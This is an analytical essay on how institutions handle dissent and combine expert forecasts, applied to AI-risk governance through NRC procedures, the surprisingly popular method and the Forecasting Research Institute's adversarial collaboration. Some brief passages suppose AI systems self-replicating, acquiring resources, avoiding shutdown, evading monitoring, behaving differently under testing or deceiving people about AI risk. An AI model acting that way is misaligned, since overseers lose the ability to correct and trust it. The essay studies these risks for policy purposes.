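Israel's military intelligence directorate has a small unit that challenges its assessments. The directorate set it up after the 1973 war, which it had considered unlikely until shortly before Egypt and Syria attacked. The unit is often known by the Aramaic phrase *ipcha mistabra*, roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, wrote in 2007 that the unit's staff were experienced officers whom other analysts respected, and that their papers went straight to the director and the main decision-makers.

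This access did not prevent another surprise. Before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people, the prevailing view was that Hamas did not want a major war. Israeli news organisations later reported that the unit had challenged this view in papers it circulated in the weeks before the attack. Because such papers are secret, outsiders cannot judge how specific they were or how many earlier ones were false alarms.

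More is known about a warning from outside the contrarian unit. The New York Times reported that in July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, told colleagues that a Hamas training exercise closely matched a plan for invading Israel that the military had obtained more than a year earlier. A colonel praised her work but considered the scenario imaginary, which she disputed. She had specific evidence and believed her warning, but it seems to have gone no further than the officers responsible for Gaza, while the contrarian unit could write directly to the people in charge.

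A unit required to disagree is also easy to discount, since its officers may write a contrary paper whether or not they see a danger. In laboratory experiments, groups have generally gained less from a devil's advocate than from members who actually disagreed. The directorate might do better to have the unit look for analysts who already disagree and take their evidence to the director.

### Which features matter

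Dissent channels need a duty to respond as well as protection from reprisals. Lochbaum's 2017 report contrasts two American nuclear plants that had to shut down for more than two years. At Millstone in Connecticut, workers kept quiet about safety problems because they feared retaliation, so better protection could have helped. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, workers reported problems, but managers left them unresolved. Leaking coolant ate through nearly six inches of the reactor vessel's lid and left about a quarter of an inch of metal.

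The case for publication is weaker. Harrison reports that staff survey results at the US Food and Drug Administration improved after the agency made differing opinions more visible, though other changes may have contributed. The State Department's fear that disclosure deters dissent is also plausible. The NRC sensibly compromises by publishing a summary of its decision and releasing the main records if the filer asks.

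None of these records can show whether an independent reviewer makes better decisions than a manager would, because nobody has sent similar objections to both and compared the results. The NRC's 24 decisions are also too few. If 5% of dissenting opinions were correct, those decisions would include about one correct dissent, and a channel that caught it would look almost the same as one that missed it. Harrison's comparison found that NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration measured how well their channels performed only through staff surveys, which can show whether people feel heard but not whether their warnings were right.

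### What an AI company or agency could copy

The most useful part of the NRC's procedure to copy is the range of disagreements it accepts. Someone who files a Differing Professional Opinion does not have to allege that anyone broke a rule. Whistleblower laws barely cover Evan Hubinger's forecast, but it would qualify here as a challenge to an established technical position. So would the Treasury analysts' view of the AI market, if the department had such a procedure.

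Non-concurrence would suit the risk reports that companies write about their models. Any employee who reviewed a draft could refuse to sign it, and the objection and the reply would go to the board before the model's release. For objections to a standing policy, a company could appoint a panel with one member chosen by the dissenter and one from an outside evaluator such as METR. An outsider is important because most of the qualified staff may have worked on the model or own shares in the company. The head of the team whose claim is in dispute should not make the decision.

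The NRC's timetable would be far too slow for an AI company. Even if the NRC met its targets, a decision and an appeal would take 212 business days, or about 42 weeks, seven times as long as Anthropic's minimum delay to its next model. A company could require an answer to a non-concurrence before release and allow a few weeks for other objections. At the NRC's rate, a company with 5,000 employees would receive about four opinions a year, which offers some reassurance to managers who expect many filings. AI staff might file more, since many have signed public statements, and the NRC's rate may be low partly because people are afraid to file.

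When an objection is a forecast, a company should also ask the dissenter for a probability and a date, and check the outcome when the date arrives. After some years it would know what share of its rejected warnings had come true. This could not be done for extinction, only for nearer events, such as whether a model will get around its monitoring within a year.

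## Ways of combining forecasts that keep a minority visible

An institution that consults many experts has to combine their answers, and some methods hide a minority forecast. Suppose ten forecasters estimate the chance of a disaster, and eight say 1% while two say 40%. The median (the middle of the ranked list) is 1%, the mean is 8.8%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 2.3%. To calculate the last of these, an analyst turns each forecast into odds (1 to 99 for the eight, 2 to 3 for the two), multiplies the ten odds together, takes the tenth root and converts the result back into a probability. If a precaution is worth buying when the risk exceeds 5%, a government that uses the mean will buy it, and one that uses the median or the geometric mean of odds will not.

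### What the averages assume

| Ten forecasts | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight at 1%, two at 40% | 1% | 2.3% | 8.8% |
| Eight at 1%, two at 90% | 1% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Eight at 0.01%, two at 40% | 0.01% | 0.06% | 8.0% |

The median is a sensible choice if outlying forecasts are mostly mistakes. It stays at 1% no matter how high the two dissenters' forecasts are, and would stay there even if four of the ten forecasters said 40%. If a fifth also said 40%, the median would jump to 20.5%.

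The mean suits an institution that thinks one of the forecasters has the right model but doesn't know which. Each of the ten then has a one in ten chance of being right, so the combined forecast is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40% = 8.8%. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of a reader who cannot tell which of two experts to trust, one at 1% and the other at 10%. The mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives only 3.2%. The mean's weakness is that differences between very low forecasts barely affect it. In the last row of the table, the eight forecasts are a hundred times lower, yet the mean falls by less than a tenth.

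The geometric mean of odds treats each forecast as a summary of evidence and averages that evidence, so it responds to how confident the majority is. On questions with known outcomes, it has usually been slightly more accurate than the mean. But one extremely confident person can dominate the result. If one of the eight forecasters who said 1% had instead said one in a billion, the result would drop from 2.3% to 0.5%.

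Sometimes no average is appropriate, because the forecasters have separate evidence that should be added together. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. An expert who has seen one toss land heads should put the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds. If two experts have each seen one head, the right combined forecast is still two thirds if they saw the same toss, but three quarters if they saw different tosses, because there have then been two heads. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that the best rule shifts gradually from averaging towards something more like voting as forecasters share less information.

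Analysts therefore often "extremise" a combined forecast, pushing it away from 50% by raising the odds to some power. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, used a power of 2.5, which an earlier study had found best for expert forecasts of international events. Applied to the ten forecasters, it would turn 2.3% into about one in 12,000. This would be a serious mistake for AI catastrophe, because most experts have read the same papers, so their evidence overlaps, and because the formula treats 50% as the natural starting point, which few people would choose for this question.

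An institution should therefore see all ten forecasts. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said that policy debates rely on forecasts that hardly anyone states, and that his team wanted to show decision-makers what each group believes. The spread matters even to an institution that accepts the mean as its own forecast. Suppose a precaution costs 5, the disaster costs 100, and a study could reveal which camp is right. Without the study, the best choice is to pay 5 for the precaution. With it, the institution would pay for the precaution only if the two dissenters were right, and would otherwise accept an average loss of 1. Its expected cost would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.8, so the study is worth up to 3.2. If all ten forecasters had said 8.8%, the same study would be worth nothing, because there would be no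 camps to tell apart.

Keeping the individual forecasts also lets an institution learn from later evidence. Suppose something happens that is ten times as likely if the danger is real. The eight should move from 1% to about 9%, and the two from 40% to 87%. The two had also given this evidence a much higher chance of appearing, so an institution using the mean should raise their combined weight from 20% to 51%. The combined forecast then rises from 8.8% to 49%. An institution that had recorded only the 8.8%, without names or reasons, could not tell whose forecasts now deserved more weight, or whether the dissenters had evidence that the others lacked.

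### The answer that is more popular than people expect

A few people may deserve extra weight because they know something the majority does not. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to detect this without knowing the correct answer or anyone's past record. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one with more support than people predicted.

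Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and historic city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. Both groups predict a high share of "yes" votes, and the method selects "no" because the actual share is lower than predicted. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) shows the same pattern in Prelec and colleagues' data on whether Seattle is the capital of Washington state. It is not, but 68% of people said yes, and the average prediction of that share was 89%.

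Prelec and colleagues explain the logic by treating each person's answer as the toss of a biased coin. In their example, 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it were not. People know both figures but not which one applies, so everyone predicts that between 60% and 90% of people will say yes. If they start out thinking the two situations equally likely and treat their own answer as evidence, those who say yes will predict 78% and those who say no will predict 66%.

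| | Actual "yes" votes | Average prediction | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia is the capital | 90% | 76.8% | Yes |
| Philadelphia is not the capital | 60% | 73.2% | No |

A majority vote would produce "yes" in both cases. Weighting votes by confidence does not reliably help, since those who were wrong about Philadelphia were about as confident as those who were right. Prelec and colleagues also prove that two questions with opposite correct answers can produce identical votes and confidence levels.

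The surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. The art prices are the closest parallel to warnings of rare disasters. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was expensive, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. A panel on AI may make the same mistake if each member lowers their estimate of the risk because catastrophes are rare and the chair then treats their agreement as additional evidence.

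All these questions already had answers when people voted. Lee and colleagues used the method to predict the 256 games of an American football season. Among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, it picked 174 winners, compared with 172.5 for a majority vote, counting a tie as half. It did much worse when they included everyone. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three more tests, with plans registered in advance. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

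| | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | Statistical model from FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all participants | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Football, high scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 2018 US elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| 2018 US elections, high scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Basketball, mostly keen followers | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

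With knowledgeable people, the method made 12.5 more correct predictions than a majority vote across 791 contests, a gain of about 1.6 percentage points. The model from the news site FiveThirtyEight did better every time. In the elections, people who rated themselves as experts did worse with the method (71.8%) than with a majority vote (77.3%), so an institution would have to test its experts' knowledge rather than rely on self-ratings.

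The newest test, by Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026) in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, extended the method to rankings. They asked 720 people to put four items in order, on subjects such as geography and films, and the method outperformed conventional voting rules. But these rankings also had known answers. So far, the method has improved answers to factual questions by a lot and predictions by only a little.

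### Why the method may fail on AI

The surprisingly popular method can only reveal what some respondents already know. Some knew that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Prelec and colleagues accept that the answer best supported by the available evidence can be wrong if that evidence is incomplete or misleading. They suggest asking which outcome is more likely "given current evidence". This is a more honest question, but the answers are still just as hard to check.

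The surprisingly popular method can also select a mistaken minority's answer. Suppose 10% of a panel think AI will probably cause human extinction, and its members guess on average that 6% think so. The method would select extinction, although the other 90% disagree. The guess may have been low only because worried academics keep quiet at work. Where experts have all read the published surveys, their predictions will be close to the actual votes, and the small difference may be noise. Someone who understood the method could also help a favoured answer by deliberately predicting low support for it.

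Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that minorities can be badly wrong, but in many situations people who know more can predict what less informed people will think. In the dispute about AI risk, each side knows the other's arguments, so probably neither side has this advantage over the other.

Martinie and colleagues adapted the idea to probabilities. Each person forecasts the chance that a statement is true and the average forecast that others will give, and a wider gap between the two gives that person more weight. On 500 school science statements, their method scored about 6.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than a simple average. The example of the ten forecasters shows the danger of using the method on a question nobody can check. If the eight expect others to average 3% and the two dissenters expect 5%, each of the eight gets a weight of 2 and each dissenter gets a weight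 of 35. The combined forecast is then 33%, and it would be the same if the dissenters had no good reason for their view but knew that the others disagreed.

Institutions should still ask experts to predict their colleagues' answers, since doing so takes little effort and could show managers that more staff share a worry than anyone assumed. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, Prelec said that "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention". An institution can give them that attention by asking for their evidence, without concluding from a formula alone that they are right.

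### Weighting by past accuracy

*Making better decisions in groups* recommends giving more weight to reliable people, but notes that someone has to decide how to assess reliability. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for expert panels at Delft University of Technology. Experts answer the questions of interest along with "seed questions", whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a central estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the truth. A good expert's ranges contain the truth about nine times in ten and are narrow enough to be useful. Cooke's method scores each expert on both qualities and multiplies the scores to get the expert's weight. It can exclude anyone who scores too low on the first.

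Weighting forecasts by test performance could increase a minority's influence or eliminate it. If the two dissenters at 40% earned half of the total weight, the weighted mean of the ten forecasts would be 20.5%. If they failed the test and received no weight, it would be 1%.

The method works only if people who do well on the seed questions also do well on the real one. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* describes a case where they plausibly do, since organisers can choose people by how well they judge training images and then show them more images of the same kind. No one can set a training question on human extinction, and in the persuasion tournament, short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to views on long-term risks. An organiser could also favour the experts' forecast of extinction by choosing seed questions about AI, or the superforecasters' forecast by choosing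 questions about green technology. Accuracy weights make more sense for capability forecasts a year or two ahead, provided the seed questions do not all depend on the same trend.

### Opponents who look for a test together

An institution can ask the two camps what would change their minds instead of combining their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023, in the adversarial collaboration that followed its persuasion tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on 11 participants who were sceptical of the danger, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were worried about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the worried participants, who were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The median sceptic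 spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

The forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
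| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The discussions did not cause all of this small movement. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

The mean and median of the final forecasts also depended on the decision to invite equal numbers from each side. The mean of all 22 was about 12% and the median 2.2%. With two sceptics for every worried participant, the mean would have been about 8%.

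Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. To show how informative the better questions were for an individual, they give the example of a sceptic who starts at 1% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, the sceptic moves to 0.4%. If it does, the sceptic moves to 3.4%, which is a large proportional change but still far below 20%.

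Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term effect on the economy were not strong cruxes, so there was little reason to expect years of surprising benchmark results to settle the argument. Sceptics said they would respond mainly to demonstrations of AI seeking power or to the development of lethal technologies, and the worried group to results in alignment research. Both sides also said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. That is reasonable if the peers have found new evidence, but it could also stop a whole group from changing its view while its members wait for one another.

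The two sides agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both put the chance of AI surpassing people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100 at about 90%. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a halving of the population, and the median worried participant saw a 40% chance. They differed mainly on timing. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450.

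The project had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so it cannot show how experts in general respond to argument. Participants in such collaborations in other fields were more likely to report some change. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% described a change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, which is not possible when the disagreement is about a catastrophe in 2100. An institution that copies the method is more likely to get a list of tests that matter to each side than agreement.

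### Commitments triggered by evidence

People who disagree on a forecast may still agree on what to do. One sceptic in the collaboration thought the policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high. The difference does matter for more burdensome measures, and for those the two sides can agree in advance on what evidence would justify acting.

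A company could promise to suspend training if an outside evaluator found that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If a suspension would cost $1 billion, a sceptic who sees a 5% chance of such a finding expects the promise to cost $50 million. Someone who sees a 60% chance expects $600 million, but thinks the money well spent. Both can agree to the promise without changing their forecasts. The best trigger may not be the best crux, because Rosenberg and colleagues ranked cruxes partly by how likely they were to happen, whereas a trigger can be what they call a "red flag", an event that most people consider improbable but that would change nearly everyone's mind.

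Dissenters can also ask for a commitment like this when they can't get the decision they want. Russell Alexander in effect asked for one with his 1976 question about the swine flu vaccine.

The main objection to triggers is that whoever sets one can move or abandon it, as Anthropic did with its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. There can be good reasons to revise a threshold, such as a flaw in the test. But institutions are most tempted to look for such reasons just before the trigger takes effect, because that is when the promise becomes hard to keep. A law or a contract with an outside body is harder to rewrite than a company policy. At a minimum, a company could publish any proposed change, and the reasons for it, some months before it applies.

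Vague triggers cause a similar problem. Even with access to Anthropic, METR could call it only plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold. A promise to act once models cross such a threshold may therefore never take effect. The agreement should specify the test, the score, who decides and what happens if the test is inconclusive.

A trigger can also come too late. GPT-5.2 reached one programming score about five years before the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had expected. A government that had planned to spend those years preparing would have had almost no time. The tests may miss the danger altogether if a model behaves differently during testing, and officials may then mistake the lack of a trigger for proof of safety.

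If a safeguard takes two years to build, its trigger must come at least two years before the danger, and nobody knows when the danger will come. Institutions can reduce this problem by preparing a measure now and using it only once the trigger comes, as with a stockpiled vaccine. "Pacing the Frontier" asks for this kind of preparation for a slowdown. Preparation costs money even if the trigger never comes, so the forecast still matters, but preparing costs much less than pausing.

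### AI systems as an outside check

Institutions can now also consult AI forecasters, which have no careers to protect. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench uses questions about data series, such as share prices, and questions from prediction markets, which more often require judgement about one-off events. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment.

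Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans at traditional forecasting questions. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A small agency that could never have afforded one can now ask an AI system for a second opinion on each step of a dissenter's argument. It could also ask the same question in several wordings to see whether the answer stays the same, which is impractical with busy experts.

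But parity on ordinary questions does not extend to conditional ones, which matter most here. Officials usually want to know, for example, how likely a serious incident is if they require safety tests and if they do not. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast may not show a policy's effect. Governments might require tests only after a frightening incident, so tests and further incidents would occur together even if the tests worked. To study causal forecasts, researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and compare the outcomes.

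Alexander reports that the top human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one within months. An institution that had used the AI forecasters to check a minority forecast of rapid progress would probably have found another reason to dismiss it.

An AI system is also less independent than it looks. Its training data include much of what the experts have read and written, so its agreement with the majority may add little new evidence. xAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most accurate forecasting systems, also have an interest in what governments believe about AI risk. Relying on an advanced AI system to judge whether such systems might deceive people means assuming that its answer is honest, which is part of what is in dispute.

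These problems matter less for narrow questions that resolve soon, such as whether a company will report a breach of its monitoring before June. An institution could put such questions to systems from several developers and score the answers alongside those of its staff and outside experts. It should ask for the separate forecasts as well as the combined one. Cassi's system, for example, draws on several models to produce a single number, and a reader who sees only that number can miss two models at 40% as easily as two people.
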